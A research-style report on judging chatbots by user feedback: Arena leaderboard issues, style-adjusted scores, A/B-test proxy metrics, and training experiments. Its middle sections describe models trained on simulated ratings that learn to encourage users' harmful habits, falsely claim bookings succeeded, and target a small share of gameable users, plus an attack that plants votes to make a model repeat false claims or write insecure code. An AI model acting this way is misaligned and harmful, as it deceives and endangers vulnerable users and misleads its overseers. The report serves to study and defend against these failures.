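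The results for inserted faults are more trustworthy than those for real complaints. A person checked the automatic decisions about which faults had been fixed. The person's agreement with those decisions, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for inserted faults but only 0.24 for real complaints, so the rise from 70% to 89% is uncertain. The test also favours revisions made with the complaint, because it asks whether they did what the complaint requested.

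The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, which excluded about half of the real ones. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that helps with the next reply, but a company shouldn't train its model to make every pasta recipe vegan. They also tested only whether complaints helped a model revise an answer. They expect complaints to be useful in training too, but did not test this.

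Neither study used thumbs, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a similar test in which they told the models only that something was wrong. With this warning, the larger model fixed 89.7% of the inserted faults, compared with 86.3% without it. The smaller model improved from 49.2% to 59.5%. These gains are much smaller than those from full complaints, and the warnings were nearly always true, whereas a real thumbs-down may only mean that the user disliked the answer.

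### Public voting on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets anyone type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Hiding the names protects the vote from the reputation effects that Morabito and colleagues found in their experiment. But people who visit a website to compare chatbots may ask different questions from people who need help with their work.

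The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry formula, described earlier for Meta's helpfulness scores, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. On Arena's scale, ignoring ties, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their matchups, and one that leads by 17 points wins about 52%.

Companies care about these scores because customers, journalists and other researchers use them to compare models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million contests and found that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model before publishing the score of one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on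 the leaderboard, though they disclosed this.

The highest of many scores will usually be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures are inconsistent. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 from testing twenty.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions differed from each other, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would produce a gain of about that size. With 3,000 independent votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high.

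Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. As LMArena pointed out, this is ordinary random variation, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But it shows that some differences in rank mean little. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, slightly further apart than chance would usually produce.

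However, if versions really do differ in how much voters like them, the winner's lead will persist no matter how many new votes are collected. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helped companies to suit millions of people's preferences. This is a reasonable defence if a company wants to measure voters' preferences. But as the formula for a selected winner's lead implies, some of that lead may come from features that please voters without making the answers more useful.

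Companies can also train on data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. They trained one model without Arena data and another with it as 70% of the mixture. On ArenaHard, a test built from prompts on the site, the win rate was 23.5% without Arena data and 49.9% with it, but the data helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 prompts, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in votes from people. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on questions like those asked on Arena without improving much elsewhere.

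### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. According to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the ranking confused users who thought the model was worse than those ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released to the public.

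The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The votes may have accurately measured how much people liked the customised version, but readers of the leaderboard took them as evidence about the public version. A company could make the same mistake if it A/B tested a model, changed it before release and still relied on the results.

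Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, requires a company that wants to publish a model's score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena's policy still lets companies test several versions privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting the number, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Arena instead marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release. The new votes correct for versions that scored well by chance, but readers still can't see how many versions a company tried or how the others scored.

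### Correcting votes for style

Voters are influenced by how an answer looks. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for the length of an answer and its number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The method adds these features to the model that calculates the scores. For answers from models A and B, it estimates

log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

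where each β is a model's score after the correction, each x is a difference in style between the two answers, such as their length, and each γ is the effect of that difference on votes. If people tend to choose longer answers whichever model wrote them, γ for length will be positive, and a model will no longer gain from length alone.

Arena reports that after the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Since the votes hadn't changed, some of the smaller models' earlier success must have been associated with how they presented their answers.

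In 2025 the operators extended the correction to the number of emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) cautions that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also be better. Likewise, a long answer may win because it includes a necessary warning, and a numbered list may make instructions easier to follow. The correction would then take away credit the model deserved.

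It can also leave in an undeserved advantage, because it adjusts only for features that the operators have chosen to count. An answer that praises a user's bad business plan may sound positive, and the newer correction would adjust for some of that. But a short, plain answer that agrees with a false claim has no unusual length, formatting or emotion to adjust for. Someone has to check the claims to find out whether voters are rewarding such answers.

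## Training experiments with simulated and planted feedback

Records of votes show only which answers users rewarded. To find out what a model would learn from those rewards, researchers have trained models on feedback they control. Usually a second language model simulates the users, so the researchers know in advance which users will reward bad answers and can see whether the chatbot learns to exploit them.

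The founding study is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe.

### The training loop

Williams and colleagues repeated the same four steps until the users' ratings stopped rising.

1. The chatbot talks to thousands of simulated users, each with a new opening situation.
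2. A language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, and discard the rest.
4. They retrain the chatbot on these labels.

For the retraining they used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. KTO suits thumbs votes because it needs only a good or bad label for each answer, whereas many other methods need two answers to the same prompt. For an answer y, training tries to reduce

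loss = 1 − σ( f · β · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − z ] )

Here f is +1 for a good label and −1 for a bad one, π(y) is the probability that the chatbot now gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it. z is the average drift from that copy, β controls how far training may move the chatbot from it, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Reducing the loss makes answers with good labels more likely and answers with bad labels less likely, whatever the user's reason for the rating.

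### What the chatbot learned in four settings

In each setting, the researchers gave users a plausible reason to reward a bad answer.

| Setting | Why a bad answer could earn a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit, even drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | The user can't see that the booking software has failed | To claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
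| Advice on actions | A user who takes a risk enjoys it at first and rates later replies more highly | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | The user likes to hear their own views | To agree, however extreme the views |

Before training, the chatbot rarely behaved harmfully, apart from some of its advice on actions, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered taking medication from work to sell, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever.

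Some of these habits carried over to other settings. The chatbot trained only on advice about actions also lied about bookings. Williams and colleagues got similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

### When only 2% of users are exploitable

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is reasonable for booking, where no user can see the error, but not for therapy talk, where many people would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, and others who did not. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it and the others as independent.

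Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its behaviour towards gameable users was almost as harmful as when they were much more common.

The notes gave the chatbot an unusually clear hint, so the researchers tried weaker hints with an even mix of the two groups. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this difference even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups started with identical descriptions and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

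In a post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even though Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data. If they are right, a company with more users would have a bigger problem, because a 2% share would contain more gameable examples.

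### Why an A/B average hides the harm

Suppose half of all votes for the current chatbot are positive. A new version raises approval from 50% to 90% among the 2% of users who are gameable and leaves it at 50% among the rest. If everyone is equally likely to vote, the overall approval rate becomes

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 50% = 50.8%

A harmless improvement that pleased every user slightly more could produce the same figure. With 20,000 independent votes in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −0.2 to +1.8 points, so the company might conclude that little had changed. By the rule of thumb from Larsen and colleagues, it would need about 62,500 votes per arm to detect the gain reliably. Even then, it would see only a small gain, and that would be a reason to release the new version.

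The company would need far fewer votes if it could compare only the gameable users in the two arms. Detecting a 40-point rise among them takes about 25 of their votes per arm, which the company could expect to find among 1,250 votes per arm from all users. In practice, it would have to guess which users were gameable. If it flagged 10% of users, including all the gameable ones, approval in the flagged group would rise by 8 points. Detecting that rise would take about 625 votes per arm from flagged users, or 6,250 per arm from all users.

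Useful breakdowns would include the topic (such as health, money or relationships), how strongly the user's first message asks for approval, and signs in earlier conversations that the user relies heavily on the chatbot. The company should define the groups using information from before the user sees either version, so that the new version can't change who is in each group. If the company checks 50 groups, a Bonferroni correction would raise the number of votes needed from gameable users from 25 to about 55.

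A jump in approval doesn't prove harm, because the new version might be much better at helping that group. Someone has to read the conversations to find out. If the new version gave harmful answers to 80% of gameable users, 1.6% of all conversations would be harmful, and a random sample of 300 would contain about five. A sample of about 30 conversations from flagged users would contain as many.

The experiment with favourite colours shows the limits of this approach, since no company would think to compare users who like red with users who like blue. To avoid having to guess the groups, a company could run the same sample of real prompts, including any stored notes about the user, through both versions and have staff grade the cases where the answers differ most.

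### Safety data and AI filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. First, they mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, which reward harmless answers. This reduced harmful behaviour only slightly in some settings, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

In therapy talk, the safety data also made the problem harder to find, because the chatbot scored better on tests of sycophancy and toxicity but kept encouraging harmful habits. Even without safety data, training on gameable feedback often had little effect on these scores, and it had none when 2% of users were gameable. The tests didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Replying to a reader of their post, the researchers guessed that adding a description of a gameable user to every test prompt would reveal much more of this behaviour, but they had not yet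 tried it.

Next the researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. They tried filtering with a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well everywhere.

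One of the two reasons the filter failed was that it missed subtle manipulation in booking and advice on actions. The chatbot stopped making false claims about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter missed this even though its input included the software error and it was instructed to look for hidden errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges can also overlook ordinary faults.

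In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. The researchers suspect it extrapolated. If mildly encouraging answers pass the filter and earn better ratings than neutral ones, training pushes the chatbot towards more encouragement, possibly beyond anything the filter would have allowed. To prevent this, a company would have to make sure users didn't prefer the worse of two acceptable answers, which is much harder than deleting unacceptable ones.

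Asking the chatbot to explain itself was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, they told it that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die from taking methamphetamine, and it concluded that the doctors were wrong.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes that a person or a simulated user rate the conversation only after seeing a simulation of what the advice led to. This should help with booking, where the user would discover that there was no ticket. It would probably help less with politics, where a user may never see an outcome that counts against the chatbot's flattery.

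### Larger models and a different training method

A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), suggests that this kind of exploitation depends on the model and the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking, and made half of the users gameable. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

They also replaced KTO with GRPO, in which the model writes five answers to the same prompt and training favours those that score better than the others. In the loop that Williams and colleagues used, a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if it scored well among a large batch of conversations. With GRPO, a model can learn a harmful answer only if at least one of its five attempts is harmful, so earlier safety training should offer more protection.

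A separate AI judge scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers measured the gap in scores between gameable users and other users. Larger models had smaller gaps in therapy talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap, but bigger gaps in advice on actions (+0.81) and politics (+0.72).

To find out why, the researchers made the advice setting more like therapy talk step by step. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from being worse. The pattern came close to that in therapy talk only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerabilities outright and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem better at following a clear warning, but also at detecting and exploiting a user's approval-seeking tone.

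The protection in therapy conversations came from safety training, not model size alone. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

Predicting which models would become harmful was difficult. Three of the Qwen models treated gameable and non-gameable users alike at the start, but one of them later exploited gameable users more than two smaller models did. Most safety benchmarks did not help with prediction. Scores on a sycophancy benchmark predicted the gap between the two groups well for advice on actions, but not for therapy talk.

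All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The trend with size also reverses between settings, so it can't be confidently extended to today's chatbots.

### Whether simulated users are realistic

No real person voted in any of these experiments. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic, such as booking software that always fails and harmful actions that lead to higher ratings. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it happens. Running the same experiment on real people would be expensive and, in a setting like therapy talk, possibly unethical.

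Their main reply is that the simulation doesn't have to describe most users. If the chatbot can learn to target 2% of users, only a small minority of real users need to give this kind of feedback for the problem to arise. People may do so because they like having their views confirmed, because they vote before they see the consequences, or because they can't see what the chatbot has done.

Such users almost certainly exist, given how real people rated sycophantic advice in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the evaluators. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because a chatbot usually has no information about the evaluator rating its answer.

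It is less clear whether real votes would teach a model to pick out these users. The simulated users rated every conversation, and one model supplied nearly all the ratings in a given setting. Few real users vote, and two vulnerable people may react differently to the same answer. Even AI raters can disagree, and Eshuijs and colleagues found low agreement between their simulated user's ratings and a second model's. A model would need more examples to learn the same pattern from noisier votes, though a large company might have enough.

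Simulated users may also reward different habits from real ones. The simulated users in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues gave higher ratings to chatbots that asked questions when giving personal advice, but Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer questions when trained to earn hearts from real users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found more signs of manipulation in a model's conversations with simulated participants than with real ones. This is a reason to expect simulations to exaggerate harm, although the comparison didn't involve training on votes.

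The experiments are still relevant to products despite these doubts, because developers train on simulated feedback too. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of research that treats simulated users as a promising way to improve language models. Reward hacking has also occurred in live products, but nobody has yet published a test of whether a model trained on real votes treats vulnerable users worse than others. A company could run one by training two otherwise identical models, one with users' votes and one without, and grading their answers to the same prompts from vulnerable users and from others.

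### Votes planted by an attacker

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one such user could change a model for everyone. The attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, but could not edit the answers or the training data. The researchers wrote prompts that led a model to produce a false statement some of the time, and voted for the answers that contained it.

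The researchers mixed these votes with examples standing in for ordinary users' feedback and used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were planted. They then tested the model without the attacker's prompts.

When the model had to choose between a sensible answer and the false claim that an invented animal existed, it chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the form of the attack. The rate reached 97% when the attacker could write the training examples directly. Planted votes also made the model more likely to choose false financial news. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

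The false claims had much less effect on answers to open questions. With up to 2,000 planted examples, the model's answers reverted to what it had learned earlier. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of its answers.

Insecure code was easier to plant. After training, the model left out a security check in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

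The training method also mattered. With Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about 11% of the time and repeated it in 5% of open answers. The effect on the multiple-choice test was far smaller than with KTO, although the paper calls the two methods' effects comparable.

The researchers tested only one defence, diluting the planted votes with honest ones, and it worked poorly. When they mixed 1,000 planted examples of false financial news with 2,000 ordinary examples, the attack succeeded 85% of the time. With 10,000 ordinary examples, it still succeeded 73% of the time. (A revised version of the paper appears to give the 73% figure for only 100 planted examples, which would make the attack much more powerful.) The researchers suggest that the honest votes don't cancel the planted ones because the honest votes are about other subjects.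 For the same reason, good feedback from 98% of users did not protect the other 2% in the therapy experiment.

A large company might collect millions of votes, which would dilute planted feedback far more than Hilel and colleagues tested. They argue that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data, but they have not shown this at such a scale. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. They told major AI providers about the attack and called for better ways of cleaning feedback data.

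Some simple precautions follow from the design of the attack, though the researchers did not test them. A company could limit how many votes from one account enter the training data, which would force an attacker to use many accounts. It could also exclude votes on answers whose wording the user dictated, and check the code each new model writes for security faults before release. An A/B test on votes would probably miss the attack, because few users would ask about the planted subject, and a programmer who saw insecure code run correctly would have no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

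## Checking a feedback metric against past experiments

A company that has run A/B tests for years can check whether changes that raised a metric in the first week also produced the results the company wanted months later. Search engines, streaming services and social networks have done this for much longer than chatbot companies, so most of the evidence comes from them.

### Bing's ranking bug

In a 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues describe a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people hadn't found what they wanted and searched again. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the ads now compared well with the results, so people clicked on more of them. Bing's executives tracked its share of all web searches and its revenue per search, and by those measures the bug looked like a great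 success.

To find a better metric, the team split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't serve as a metric, because the company fixes it when it divides users between the arms. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a fall can mean that people found their answer sooner or gave up. The team therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, assuming that satisfied people come back more often.

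Sigerson and colleagues cite a later experiment that supports this assumption. Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users put more effort into their queries to finish the same tasks, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Sessions per user measures return visits, so it suits a search engine better than a chatbot that people return to because they enjoy its flattery. It is also hard to measure precisely. A longer test narrows the confidence interval for most metrics, but for sessions per user, the variation between users grows as the test goes on and cancels the benefit of the extra data. Bing had to put more users into the test each day instead of running it longer.

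### Comparing effects across many tests

Suppose a company has 100 past tests that ran long enough to show both a short-term metric, such as thumbs-up votes in the first week, and a long-term outcome, such as whether people were still subscribed after six months. It can plot each test as a point, with the effect on votes along the bottom and the effect on subscriptions up the side. The slope of a line fitted to the points estimates how much subscriptions tend to change when votes rise by one unit. The company can also count how often the two effects have the same sign.

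A plot like this can make a useless metric look good. If chance puts keener users in the test arm, votes and subscriptions will both be higher there, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe how a company can see this problem by shuffling the users from its old tests into fake arms and plotting those results too. These plots contain no real effects, but metrics that are correlated across users will still appear strongly related.

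Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, work out the size of the distortion. If each test splits n users equally between two arms, the slope across a large number of tests will be

(C + 4c/n) / (V + 4v/n)

C is the covariance between the true effects on the two metrics across tests, and V is the variance of the true effects on the short-term metric. Lower-case c and v are the same quantities measured among individual users. The slope the company wants is C/V.

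Bibaut and colleagues give the example of clicks and purchases. People who click more may also buy more, which makes c positive. But a change that turns links into clickbait can raise clicks and lower purchases, which makes C negative. With invented values of C = −0.3, V = 1, 4c/n = 0.6 and 4v/n = 1, the true slope is −0.3 but the plotted slope is +0.15. The company would wrongly conclude that changes that raise clicks also raise purchases. Plotting more tests of the same size would make the company more confident in the wrong slope. With ten times as many users in each test, the plotted slope would be −0.22, which has the right sign.

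The company can estimate c and v accurately from its whole user base and subtract the two noise terms. Bibaut and colleagues tried this on 96 comparisons at Netflix. The uncorrected slope was about 50% steeper with one million users from each test than with 15 million. The correction typically removed about 63% of the bias in the covariance.

Another remedy is to estimate the short-term effect from half of each test's users and the long-term effect from the other half, so that the two estimates no longer share noise. In the invented example, this gives a slope of −0.3/3, or −0.1. The sign is right, but the slope is too shallow because noise in the short-term estimates still spreads the points horizontally.

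### Results from Netflix and Google

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a metric's first 14 days to predict its average over 63 days, for 1,098 arms from 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms. The prediction and the actual result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. No arm that would have been launched based on the prediction turned out to be significantly harmful.

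The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the two-month result was not significant for about 79% of arms. A rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right for all of those. The 95% also conflicts with the other published figures. The two-week prediction was not significant for about 86.5% of arms, so it must have disagreed with the two-month result for at least about 7.5% of them, which limits agreement to about 92.5%.

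Of the arms that Netflix would have launched based on the prediction, 79% also won at two months, and these included 65% of all two-month winners. Zhang and colleagues think this is good enough. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed winners, but a two-week cycle could allow up to four times as many tests.

Netflix was predicting a metric from its own early values, and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. The results are good evidence that an early reading of this metric predicts a later one. The comparison didn't test whether the metric reflects how much people benefit from Netflix.

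At Google, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 tests of a recommendation system to compare proxies for a long-term outcome, which they don't name. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the proxy's estimated effect within a test, and signal is the variance of its true effects across tests. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, as they roughly did here, the two signs agree with probability ½ + arcsin(quality)/π. The last column gives this probability for Google's figures.

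| Proxy | Tests with a significant change | Quality | Implied sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.174 | 56% |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.258 | 58% |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.030 | 51% |
| Weighted combination | 18% | 0.302 | 60% |

Even the best proxy would match the direction of the long-term effect only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the same formula's assumptions, the figure rises to about 74% for a test whose effect on the proxy is two standard deviations above average. A small rise in a proxy is therefore weak evidence of a long-term gain.

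The best weights also depend on the size of the test. In a very large test, a company can use a noisy proxy that is closely related to the outcome, but in a smaller one it does better with a less noisy proxy, even if that proxy is less closely related to the outcome.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to estimate how much its main long-term metric would have gained in total under each of several launch rules. As a result, Netflix adopted a new combination of metrics, which it later computed for 257 tests.

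Comparable records for chatbots are scarce. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues studied a single update to an Amazon chatbot. Based on votes, users' ratings appeared to rise by 0.164. But ratings predicted from a language model's quality scores, which didn't require anyone to vote, fell by 0.059. The researchers suspect that the people who voted were unrepresentative.

This is weak evidence against thumbs votes. Zhao and colleagues compared February with March instead of assigning users at random, and the apparent rise is based on 134 votes. Among all 270 votes from those months, the thumbs-up share fell from 17% to 15%. They also assume that the update could affect ratings only through the quality scores, which would be wrong if the update changed the chatbot's tone.

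### Changes unlike any in the record

Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues generally agreed that a proxy works only among similar experiments. A relationship learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for a change to ranking. As an example of gaming a metric, one participant described a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, so it starts sending people a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the reason it predicted activity on day 60 no longer holds. A chatbot that promised to check on its users in a week could distort a seven-day return rate in the same way.

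The participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. But they named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, such as the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, so a short test would have favoured removing the filters, but after two years they were less active.

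A change to a chatbot's honesty or tone seems more like these cases than like a bug fix, so chatbot updates may often be among the changes whose early results are most misleading. This is only an analogy, since nobody has published a two-year test of a flattering chatbot.

Past experiments also include few long-term results for harmful changes, because companies usually stop a test that is going very badly. Companies therefore have to assume that a proxy works as well for losses as for gains.

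Test results can also differ from a product's effect after release because people find new uses for it. Chou and colleagues imagine a two-week test of a coding agent in which people mostly fix routine bugs. After the release, they start using it to move whole projects to new software. Statisticians can reweight the results if the mix of tasks changes, but reweighting can't recover the effect on a task that nobody tried during the test.

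### Novelty, slow effects and seven-day tests

A novelty effect occurs when some users try a change just because it is new, which inflates its effect for a few days. When Pinterest introduced badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The opposite is a primacy effect, which occurs when experienced users are slower at first because they are used to the old design.

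Most trends that teams see in the first few days are due to chance, however. Suppose a change has no effect and the test adds the same number of new users on each of 21 days. The standard error on the first day is √21, or about 4.6, times as large as on the last. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the final 95% bounds. The estimate then drifts back towards zero, and a team that wants its feature to succeed can mistake a recovery from a bad first day for users growing to like the feature. Kohavi and colleagues could not find a test in which novelty or primacy had reversed the direction of a significant effect and left it significant.

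Slow effects may be a bigger problem for a company that judges chatbots by return visits. On social media, according to the workshop's participants, a ranking change can take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up along an exponential curve with a 30-day half-life, then by day seven it has reached

1 − 2^(−7/30) ≈ 15%

of its final size. By the rule of thumb from Larsen and colleagues, detecting an effect that small would take about 45 times as many users as detecting the full one. A flat seven-day return rate therefore doesn't rule out a large change in retention.

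### What users learn over months

In a long test, the difference between the arms combines how users react to each version today with what they have learned from months of use. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found a way to separate the two when they studied whether Google's users were learning to ignore ads.

A simple way to measure how a new version changes users' habits is to give both arms the same version once the test is over. Any difference that remains must come from what users experienced earlier. But this gives no answer until the test ends, so researchers can run a second experiment alongside it. Each day they draw a fresh random group from a large pool of users who normally see the old version, and show them the new version for that day. They can then track how habits change during the test by comparing each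 day's group with people who have seen the new version all along.

People's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen before, and it approached a new level roughly exponentially. The effects on phones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads there by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business. Each study took about three months, so even Google had few data points for building a model.

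A chatbot company could use the same design to test how flattery affects people. It could give one group a flattering model and the other a plain-spoken one for three months, then switch both groups to the same model and see which group questions more of the model's mistakes.

Companies also keep holdout groups. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how platforms such as Facebook keep some users out of all their tests to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. For a chatbot, a holdout could reveal a slow drift towards ingratiating behaviour, though not which update was responsible. The company would have to keep an old model running and withhold improvements from the holdout group, though it should still give them urgent safety fixes.

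### Offline evaluations before and after the test

Live tests take weeks, and most ideas fail them. At Spotify, about 12% of A/B tests end with the team releasing a change that had a positive result, though the team learns something valid from about 64%, for instance that an idea doesn't work. Spotify recommends discarding weak candidates with offline evaluations first, so that more of the live tests are worth running.

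After the A/B test, Spotify runs the language model that graded the candidates on the data from both arms. If the version with the higher grades also did better with users, the company has more reason to trust the grader. If not, it adjusts the grader. This makes sense when users can recognise good work. But if the grader gives flattery low grades and users return more often when they are flattered, adjusting the grader to match retention would make it give flattery high grades. A grader of accuracy or sycophancy needs to be calibrated against expert judgement instead.

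Chou and colleagues describe a useful intermediate step called shadow evaluation, in which the company runs the current and new models on the same live prompts but shows users only the current model's answers. Suppose each model is right 88% of the time and exactly one of them is right on 6% of prompts. Comparing the models on separate samples would then take about 3.5 times as many graded prompts as comparing them on the same prompts. Because users can't reply to answers they don't see, the method can't show how a conversation with the new model would have developed.

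Some companies hope to use a language model to predict what users would do instead of testing on live users. Persson and colleagues tried this on thousands of past headline tests from Upworthy. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, how often a typical user would click on each headline. The raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. A linear correction based on past tests still missed the true effect by 3.8 standard errors, while more flexible machine-learning corrections came within the margin of error.

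Headlines are close to an ideal case, because the tests are all alike and language models were trained on a great deal of text about what makes people click. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that the corrections are least trustworthy for new kinds of change, where a company would most like to avoid a live test. A correction may also become invalid when the provider updates the model.

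Even a perfect simulation would reproduce real users' preference for flattering answers, so testing with simulated users can't replace checking whether the answers are correct.

### Guardrails in practice

A team can use a guardrail metric to fix a change as well as to reject it. Bing (2013) describes a test that added extra links to ads. Revenue rose but measures of user engagement got worse, probably because the ads took up more of the page. The team then lowered the average number of ads per search. The feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year, and its effect on users became neutral.

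According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on A/B testing, Bing's overall criterion weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience. Because a weighted score lets a large gain on one measure offset a loss on another, a guardrail, which does not allow this, is better for harm that the company should not accept in exchange for popularity. Chou and colleagues likewise note that rare but damaging failures may be enough to block a launch even when average quality improves.

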